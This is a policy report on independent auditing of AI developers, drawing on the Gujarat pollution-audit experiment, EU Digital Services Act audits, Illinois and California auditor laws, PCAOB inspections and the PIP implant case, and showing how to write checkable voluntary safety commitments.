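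Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants that still chose their own auditors. These auditors had reported 93 per cent of readings for airborne particles as within the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the colleges' repeat readings were over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would look compliant without looking too good. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

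Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants that had not chosen them, so better auditors don't explain the change.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system about six months after the last audits, mostly because they released less water pollution. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It rarely threatened to close a plant slightly over the limit, but it usually threatened closure or cut off the power when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

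The fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of it, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The researchers also can't tell how much each part of the package contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not randomize the bonus separately. The experiment lasted only two years, and they acknowledge that auditors and back-checkers might learn to collude over a longer period.

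The results convinced Gujarat's regulator to change its rules in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes new guidelines that require auditors to be randomly assigned, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that auditors receive a fee set in advance.

### From factories to AI developers

An AI developer that chooses and pays its auditor creates the same conflict of interest as a textile plant in Gujarat that did so. Certificates, rotation of auditors and the threat of losing a licence did little there while nobody checked the readings. Audit contracts often include a clause that separates the fee from the result, but this is also too weak on its own because the auditor still wants to be hired again. Outsiders can use the price as a clue. If a developer pays $100,000 for what it describes as several months of deep investigation,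 somebody has probably skipped some of the work.

The plants that cleaned up were mainly those at risk of closure, so an honest audit probably changes a company's behaviour only if someone acts on its findings.

Other parts of the Gujarat system would be harder to copy. Its auditors measured physical quantities against numerical limits, whereas two honest AI auditors may disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. Paying them for accuracy would require an agreed right answer, and could penalise the one auditor who found a problem the others missed. Back-checks would work better for the factual parts of an audit. A second team could rerun a sample of the tests or confirm that a recorded approval took place. The developer would have to keep a copy of the exact version audited, because the product may have changed several times before the back-check.

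Random assignment is also less attractive with so few auditors. In the experiment's first year, 42 firms were auditing plants of broadly similar kinds. A random draw from three or four AI auditors might pick one that has no biologist or has a stake in a rival developer. Having a regulator or an independent body choose from a shortlist of qualified auditors would be better, and would still stop a developer from shopping for a lenient one. Appointments could last several years, since Duflo and colleagues note that longer terms may suit auditors who have to learn a complicated client's affairs.

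Central payment should be easier to arrange. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million audit costs 0.2 per cent of revenue, so a levy on the largest companies could fund audits of all of them. Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers, who need accurate estimates of risk. But insurers care most about losses they would have to cover, which may exclude much of the harm to the public. Brundage and colleagues endorse no particular model because there is so little evidence, but they called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

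### The first Digital Services Act audits

The EU's Digital Services Act uses the arrangement that Gujarat abandoned, with more safeguards. Very large platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year, and they choose the auditor. The fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so in the next 12. It can audit the same platform for at most ten years running. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer the auditor's questions.

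The first reports came out in late 2024, most of them written by large accounting firms. EY audited Google and Meta, for example, and KPMG audited TikTok. Several reports contained negative conclusions on particular obligations. This shows that auditors can criticize a company that pays them, at least when the law requires publication and the regulator can investigate the same conduct itself.

But the reports also show how a client can influence an audit without asking for any favours. The Act uses open-ended terms, and auditors often judged compliance by the platform's own definitions and benchmarks. When they reviewed a platform's assessment of risks to society, they could more easily confirm that it had followed a process than that it had identified the right risks. Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on obligations that the Commission was already investigating, so readers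 got no independent opinion on the most disputed points.

Nobody has repeated a random sample of these audits and published the results. The negative findings show that the auditors caught some failures, but without repeat audits we cannot calculate how many they missed.

### Who sees the result

Some readers will not be able to see an auditor's full report, as with a regulator's files. Brundage and colleagues would give the full text to the company's board, senior executives and in some cases regulators. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. That statement matters because a company can mislead readers without saying anything false, by leaving out the worst finding.

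The auditor can also tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. METR could do this for Anthropic's material because it had read an unredacted version.

Developers should be able to correct factual errors in a draft, but the contract should not let them veto or delay the conclusions. The safest approach is to print the developer's objections next to the findings. Readers should be suspicious if they can find only the developer's own account of an audit, or if the report appears long after the release of the model it covers.

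### What Illinois requires

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move beyond documents that developers write about themselves. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes on the bill of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications, audit content and the protection of company secrets addressed concerns from Anthropic and others.

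The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks. That section requires a developer to publish a framework and comply with it, so the auditor has to check what the developer does as well as what it has written. The audit doesn't have to cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which come under other sections.

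The main audit clauses are as follows:

| Subject | What the Act says |
|---|---|
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. |
| Competence | The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. It must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. |
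| Access | The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may insist on confidentiality and review on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. |
| Report | It must say whether the developer "substantially complied", explain material deviations, assess internal controls, and describe the methods, the evidence and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. |
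| Publication | Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. |

These rules would expose several kinds of weak audit, because readers will be able to see who did the work, what they looked at and whether they had conflicts of interest. The attorney general can also seek a penalty from a developer that skips the audit.

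The developer still makes most of the important choices. It selects the auditor and negotiates the fee, and the Act sets up no body to register or inspect auditors. The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would disqualify a firm. An auditor can serve for any number of years, and a developer can replace one it finds too critical.

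The developer also writes much of the standard. The Act lists the subjects a framework must address, but the developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities and decides which safeguards to apply, so a lenient framework would pass here too.

The access clause gives the auditor "materials" and doesn't mention the model or staff interviews. An auditor could reasonably argue that it needs both, but a developer might offer only documents. The Act also doesn't specify how long an audit should last or how much testing it should include, so a brief review and a six-month investigation might both satisfy it.

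Even the state may not see the full audit report. The developer redacts it for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal reasons, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. On request, the agency and the attorney general get access to the report "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted report they hold from the public-records law, which suggests that legislators expected them to obtain one sometimes, but the audit clauses give them no clear right to demand it. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterwards, so it should be available if a court orders its release.

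The first reports may take some time to appear. The Act takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to adopt a framework and retain an auditor begin a year later. The Act sets a deadline for publishing a report once it is finished, but not for finishing it. An auditor who starts early in 2028 may have only a few weeks of compliance with the Illinois rules to examine.

A developer that wants outsiders to trust its audit can use the contract to fill many of these gaps. It can ask an independent body to pick the auditor for a fixed term of several years, and give up the right to dismiss the auditor for an unwelcome finding. It can also let the auditor write the public summary, and it can send the state the full report without waiting for a request.

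## Holding the auditors themselves to account

A well-written contract can give an auditor better access and a freer hand, but usually only the developer can enforce it. Customers, regulators and the public need some other way to find out whether the auditor did its job, and to make it pay if it didn't. Older audit professions rely on five instruments:

| Instrument | How it works | Condition it supplies | Main gap |
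|---|---|---|---|
| Entry conditions | Only auditors with a licence, registration or accreditation may sell audits, or claim official recognition | Information about who the auditors are, and something for them to lose | Says little about the work they go on to do |
| Inspection | An outside body reads a sample of the auditor's files | Information, and justification when inspectors question the audit team | Most files stay closed |
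| Misconduct reports | Staff, clients or other auditors tell an authority about bad work | Information | Somebody has to know and be willing to speak |
| Discipline | An authority fines, suspends or bars the auditor | Consequences, and justification if there is a hearing | Needs evidence from somewhere else |
| Liability | People who relied on the audit sue | All three, because a court can order documents, hear witnesses and award damages | Comes after the harm, and many victims can't sue |

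Entry conditions for auditors vary widely in strength. An authority must judge an applicant competent before granting a licence. An accreditation body makes a similar judgement, usually against an international standard, and checks again later. A register may only record who is in business, so a registration number on an auditor's website can be weaker evidence of competence than it appears.

Courts have kept auditors' liability narrow. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors who lost money in a failed computer maker sued the accountants who had approved its books. The California Supreme Court held that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client. Other people can sue over a careless statement only if the auditor knew of them and meant the report for their benefit. The judges worried that auditors would face losses out of proportion to their fault, since the client prepares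 the accounts and the auditor only checks them. An AI auditor could make the same argument about a developer's model. Someone with a physical injury might have a stronger claim than an investor, but this is an open question for AI audits. A customer who wants to rely on a report can at least ask to be named in it as an intended reader.

### California's two laws

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Senate Bill 813 lets the state recognise especially capable auditors, and Assembly Bill 1405 requires auditors to register.

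SB 813 calls a recognised auditor an independent verification organisation (IVO). Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency designates auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing how to measure them. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules. Applicants must submit their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider their technical staff, handling of conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result.

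The agency must also write a procedure for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. The grounds it has to consider are failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence.

Every IVO must report each year to the agency and the Legislature, which gives legislators a basis for questioning it. But the report only has to summarise the IVO's methods and list changes in its governance, funding and application details. The IVO doesn't have to disclose how many audits it did, how many companies failed to meet the requirements or which problems it missed.

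No company has to hire an IVO. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to register first, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An organisation that only tests whether a model can help make a weapon might therefore not need to register.

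An auditor registers by giving the agency its contact details, a list of the California laws it audits under, any certifications it holds, and its operating procedure, including the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes all this with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. It sets no exam, and the law doesn't require it to check competence before registering an auditor. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* therefore exaggerates when it says the two laws create a "state licensing process".

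Once registered, an auditor has to follow rules on conflicts of interest:

1. It may not audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count as such a tie.
2. It may not assess anything that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company.
3. Its staff may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on the audit.
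4. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

The audit report must describe the scope, the results, possible remedies and the limits of the work, including any gaps in access. This information would help outsiders a great deal, but the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

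Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and an auditor may not stop its employees from doing so or punish them for it. The agency may investigate a report but does not have to. A violation is grounds for removal from the register and for referral to the attorney general. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

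The two laws provide a fair amount of information about auditors before anyone hires them, and a possible consequence for misconduct afterward. Oversight is weak between those points because neither law sets up routine inspections. The agency will seldom see an audit file unless someone complains, and neither the auditor nor the client is likely to complain about an audit that is too lenient. A junior member of the audit team may be the only person who knows about the problem and is bothered by it. The agency could use its rule-making power to require a yearly list of audits and request a few files, although an auditor might object that the law provides for investigations only after a report.

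Licensed accountants still register, but they satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards. If the agency concludes that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The board knows how to judge a conflict of interest, but it is less clear how it would judge a complaint that an accountant ran a worthless test on a language model.

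### What California dropped

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces how the bill became less ambitious before it was enacted. In one earlier version, the attorney general would have approved private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The enacted law makes an audit under a standard identified through the scheme only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

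A later version of the bill would have set up a seven-member commission. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) described the two standards the commission would have written, a minimum one for legal compliance and an advanced one for safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. That was a reasonable objection to the commission, but the final law dropped the two standards too. The agency now has to consider existing standards, and each IVO proposes its own benchmarks. Working groups will advise on the criteria, and they must include engineers from competing AI companies, who will help decide what their own future auditors have to know.

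Earlier drafts of AB 1405 barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after finishing the audit. The enacted version also dropped this rule, so an auditor can apply to the company within days of signing the report.

### Virginia's study and the international standard

An earlier draft of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) would have required verification organisations to hold a state licence. The version that passed, printed in *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), instead directed a legislative commission to study the risks, the available ways to measure them, other states' practices and the cost. If the commission favoured a scheme, it also had to say whether licensing was feasible and whether the Virginia Information Technologies Agency or another body could run it. Its report was due by 1 November 2026, and the Transparency Coalition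 expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

The choice of agency could be a problem. *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* (Mirshahi, 2026) reports that Virginia has unclear rules on AI and no guidance on assessing AI risks. An agency with those gaps would struggle to judge how good an auditor is.

An international alternative already exists for one kind of audit. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, for example by assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. Private certifiers check companies against it and issue certificates. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. It builds on a general standard for certifiers, whose rules include a ban on certifying a management system within two years of advising on it. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements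 specific to AI, such as the expertise the certifiers' auditors need.

A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, can assess a certifier against ISO/IEC 42006. Its assessors read files, question staff and watch some audits, and the body can suspend or withdraw accreditation. On paper this meets all three conditions. The public sees little of it, however, because accreditation bodies usually publish who is accredited but not what the assessors found. The certifier also pays for its own accreditation. In most places it can sell certificates without being accredited, so a buyer should check for the accreditation body's mark.

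An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also covers only how a company manages AI, so it is no evidence that a particular model is safe.

### How the United States inspects financial auditors

Financial auditing has the routine inspections that California left out. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The board registers the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms and can fine or bar them. It answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which appoints its members and approves its budget.

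The PCAOB annually inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients and inspects the rest every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Inspectors choose some audits because they look risky and others at random. They read the working papers and question the team. If the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence, the audit goes into Part I.A of the firm's public inspection report, alongside the firm's written response.

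The PCAOB initially keeps its criticism of the firm's general quality control confidential. If the firm doesn't satisfy the board within 12 months, the board publishes the criticism, as it did with one firm's report in March (PCAOB, 2026). This is a clever compromise between learning and punishment, since a firm can admit a weakness privately but can't ignore it without being exposed.

The share of inspected audits in Part I.A has moved a great deal at the four largest firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC:

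| Inspection year | Big Four deficiency rate |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) reports deficiency rates for 2025 ranging from 5 per cent at Deloitte and EY to 13 per cent at KPMG. The rates at the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were 34 and 33 per cent. Inspectors faulted 66 per cent of the brokerage firm audits they examined in 2025, down from more than 75 per cent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

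These failure rates are high for a mature profession, but they need careful interpretation. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's own association, notes in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that the inspected audits may not represent a firm's work as a whole and that a deficient audit doesn't prove the accounts were wrong. The samples can also be small. PwC had six deficient audits out of 64, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, so one more would have raised its rate by about 1.6 percentage points.

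The sudden improvement in 2025 is harder to explain. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that it was chance at 1 in 14,000. Auditors may have improved, and Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, reports gains across a broad range of firms. The PCAOB credited its own pressure for the smaller improvement in 2024. But the inspectors may also have changed their methods or become more lenient. Accounting Today notes that the board and its inspection programme were "mostly reconstituted" by the time the results came out. Canadian Accountant reports that the board had survived an attempt to abolish it, that its chair had left, apparently at the request of the head of the SEC, and that its budget had been cut by 9 per cent.

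The published rates don't show which explanation is right. An inspectorate for AI auditors could avoid this problem by publishing how it selects files and how many hours it spends on each, and by grading some files under both the old and new methods whenever it changes them.

Two studies suggest that inspecting auditors improves their work. Several foreign governments kept PCAOB inspectors out, so *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors of US-listed foreign companies who could face inspection with those who couldn't. Auditors who could were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) found that auditors issued more adverse opinions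 on clients' controls after inspectors had criticised more of their work. Neither study is a randomized experiment, and countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways from those that don't.

Publishing the inspection reports seems to have had less effect. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that companies didn't appear to use the reports when choosing an auditor. They attributed this partly to the secrecy around quality control. If companies don't use the reports, the effect of inspections comes mainly from the audit firms' dealings with the inspectors.

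Auditors can also cheat an inspection. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and then revised some of the files. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. AI auditors would face the same temptation, since they would most want to hire the few people qualified to inspect them.

An AI inspectorate would also have few files to choose from. Suppose an auditor completes eight audits a year and does two of them badly. An inspector who picks two files at random has a 46 per cent chance of finding at least one bad audit. With three files, the chance is 64 per cent. Inspecting three files out of eight is feasible, though checking more than a third of an auditor's work would seem excessive by the standards of accountancy.

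### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to an estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide. It filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. EU law required a private certifier, called a notified body, to check PIP's quality system, and PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland for this.

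TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit, and PIP hid the evidence of its fraud before the inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. French health officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, and a court later sent PIP's founder to prison.

PIP was bankrupt, so patients sought compensation from its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued it for €40,000, arguing that checking delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a product might not comply. The court added that the law was meant to protect patients, but left national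 law to decide whether they could claim damages.

Schmitt lost in Germany because nothing had alerted TÜV Rheinland to the fraud. But in another PIP case in 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In France, courts issued several conflicting judgments before the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light, that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

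Under the EU court's rule, a certifier must investigate further only after it sees a warning sign, so it is legally safer not to look very hard. Legislators can correct this by listing steps every auditor must take even when it suspects nothing. The EU did so for medical devices, where notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples. The equivalent steps for an AI audit, neither of which AB 1405 requires, would be to compare the model under examination with the one customers use and to check the developer's account of its training runs against its computing bills.

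### Too few auditors and too few clients

In the letter that the California Assembly committee quotes, the Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups call the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and complain that it lacks standards, rules of professional conduct and resources. Their complaint is reasonable, given how few specialists work in the field, and stricter entry conditions could make the shortage worse. When the EU tightened its rules for notified bodies after the PIP scandal, many dropped out, and manufacturers queued for the rest. In 2023 the EU had to postpone its deadlines for older devices to as late as 2028, partly because there were too few certifiers.

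Fees could also keep small auditors out. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier draft of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The enacted law lets the agency charge registration fees up to its reasonable costs. If 50 auditors shared $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. A five-person laboratory could not afford that, though a large accounting firm would hardly notice it. Fees in proportion to audit income would be fairer.

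The shortage is a good reason to phase the rules in, and California has allowed more than two years before registration becomes compulsory. It is a weaker reason to have no rules, since customers can't easily spot a bad auditor when there are few good ones to compare it with. AB 1405 also requires an audit team to have the necessary skills collectively, so accountants can check the approvals while scarce engineers test the model. Having more auditors, and licences to show they are qualified, won't make unreliable tests reliable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) stresses how hard it still is to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

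A handful of developers will provide most of the work, which makes auditors reluctant to offend them. Anthropic has proposed paying evaluators from government money or a shared fund. The small market also makes auditors harder to discipline. If only three are qualified, removing one could leave its clients with nobody to hire. American prosecutors faced a similar problem in 2005, when KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters. Arthur Andersen had collapsed three years earlier after its indictment over Enron. The prosecutors let KPMG pay $456 million and avoid a trial, and many observers concluded that they didn't want to lose another large firm.

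An authority therefore needs penalties it can realistically use. It could bar the individual who led a bad audit, stop the firm from taking new clients for a year, or make it redo the work at its own expense. The PCAOB can fine firms and bar individuals. AB 1405 itself provides only for removal and referral, so California's agency may have to choose between a drastic penalty and handing the case to someone else.

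### Certificates that protect the developer

A developer that has passed an audit will cite it in court if its model hurts someone. Supporters of legal protection argue that companies won't volunteer for scrutiny unless they get something in return. This argument is serious in the case of SB 813, because using an independent verification organization (IVO) is voluntary and the final version of the bill removed the most valuable reward for doing so.

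But the presumption in the earlier version would have shifted much of the burden of a lenient audit from the developer to the victim, who had no part in choosing the auditor and would have had to show what the auditor missed. The PIP patients had great difficulty doing that even after the fraud was public. The enacted wording is better because a court can give a thorough audit more weight than a superficial one. AB 1405 also requires the report to include a section on the audit's limits, which will help a victim's lawyer who obtains the report learn what the auditor didn't examine.

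Customers and insurers could still reward good audits by offering better terms. A legislature that wants a stronger incentive could offer protection only for audits that an inspector has reviewed and judged sound.

### Different rules in different states

Technology companies also fear a separate audit regime in every state. The Business Software Alliance's *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) opposed an earlier draft of California's register. In Virginia, Chamber of Progress, another industry group, said House Bill 797 would add "regulatory complexity without clear evidence" that it would protect people better. From 2029, an auditor working across the country could face California's register, Illinois's audit rules and perhaps a Virginia licence.

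For now, the rules overlap more than they conflict. An auditor can satisfy two independence rules by meeting the stricter one, and SB 813 requires the agency to accept reports prepared for similar requirements where practicable. The more likely problem is paying several times for much the same paperwork. A real conflict could arise if one state required an auditor to disclose something that another ordered it to keep secret.

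A federal licence would reduce the duplication. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license verification organisations, review their audits and revoke licences. Large developers would need to be verified twice a year. The draft would meet more of the three conditions than either Californian law, because the licensing body would receive the results.

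A single national overseer is risky because one budget cut or change of leadership can weaken the inspection of every auditor at once, as the PCAOB's recent history shows. States could lower costs without that risk by recognising each other's registrations and sharing inspection findings, while each kept the power to remove an auditor from its own market.

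## Writing a voluntary commitment that outsiders can check

Auditors often have to judge a developer by its own promises, so the wording matters. A promise is checkable when two outsiders with the same evidence would agree on whether the company kept it. It needs six parts: a named act, a threshold, a date, a responsible person, evidence that the company will publish, and a rule for changing the promise. Safety frameworks already contain some of these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes many of the frameworks' clauses as "if-then commitments", in which the company takes a certain step if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability.

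Companies' promises to governments are looser. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from seven AI companies. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Sixteen companies, many of them the same ones, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Four others joined later.

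Asking the companies what they have done doesn't help much. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute at New York University, asked signatories to describe their progress on each numbered White House commitment. Amazon's reply (Schrantz, 2025) didn't follow the numbering. Its paragraph on security covered the encryption of customers' data but didn't mention model weights, which the companies had promised to protect. Google went through the list, but it cited signing the Seoul commitments, another set of promises, as evidence that it was sharing safety information with governments and other companies.

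### Rewriting a White House clause

Commitment seven reads, in part: "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". These teams deal with harmful uses of a company's products, such as fraud. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a company credit if it named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI failed, although it scored highest in the study overall. Another reader could defend different results, because "empowering" a team might mean giving it money, staff or a veto.

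Each step below removes one source of disagreement. The numbers are only examples.

1. Name the act. A veto leaves a clearer trace than a budget or a seat at meetings, so the first draft is: "The head of trust and safety can stop the release of a new model." The company also has to define "release". Here it means the first time anyone outside the company can use the model, even if the company calls it a preview or an experiment.
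2. Set a threshold. A veto that the head never has to use proves little. The company therefore promises not to release a model that complies with more than 1 per cent of at least 1,000 test requests for prohibited help. Participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify, so the company should publish its grading rules and the types of request, though it can keep the exact wording secret.
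3. Fix the dates. Testing starts at least 14 days before release, and the results appear on the day of release. "Promptly" could mean two days or two months.
4. Name a person by job title. The head of trust and safety signs the results, and only the chief executive can overrule the limit. A forum then knows whom to question.
5. Specify the evidence. The company publishes a short record that contains every fact a scorer needs.
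6. Add a rule for changes. Without one, the company could raise the limit to 5 per cent on the morning of a release.

The finished clause is much longer than the original:

> Before anyone outside the company can use a new model or version, including a preview, the head of trust and safety will test it with at least 1,000 requests for prohibited help. Testing will begin at least 14 days before release. If the model complies with more than 1 per cent of the requests, the company will not release it unless the chief executive overrules this limit in writing. On the day of release, the company will publish a record signed by the head of trust and safety. The record will give the test dates, the number of requests, the number the model complied with, and any decision to overrule the limit, with the reasons. The company will announce any change to this promise 60 days in advance, and no change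 will apply to a model already in testing.

Before adopting a clause like this, the company should ask two people who had no part in drafting it to apply it to the records of ten invented releases. Some of these should be hard to judge, such as a model that 200 selected customers tried a week before its launch. If they disagree about a case, the wording needs more work.

Because this promise is more precise, the company could keep it and still halve the team's budget, which the original wording might have covered. The company could also choose a limit that it knows its models will meet. The clause also leaves out use inside the company. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. A separate clause could require testing before, say, 100 employees get access, and require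 the company to give the record to an auditor if the model is still secret.

Outsiders also have to trust the company's count unless somebody with access checks it. Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi company G42 have promised to commission outside reviews of whether they follow their safety frameworks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025).

### How 16 companies scored on the White House commitments

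Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. They collected what the 16 companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

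Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but about half of the final scores were positive, and two people giving positive scores at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the commitments.

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
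| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average score was 52 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores and averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten averaged about 40 per cent.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The three indicators were cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of them, and none met all three. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

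The best result, 92 per cent for marking AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models got the points automatically.

The overall scores also depend on how many indicators each commitment happened to have. Public reporting had seven and rewards for finding flaws had two, so reporting counts three and a half times as much. Meta could score zero on weight security and still reach 67 per cent overall.

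### What the scores leave out

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. The companies promised to publish proof only in commitment six, on public reporting. For example, only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats, but large technology companies commonly have one, so most of the 15 zeros on that measure probably reflect a lack of disclosure more than a lack of action.

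Companies have good security reasons to withhold some of this information, but for each of the three security indicators, at least one company published enough to pass. The others could probably do the same without much risk.

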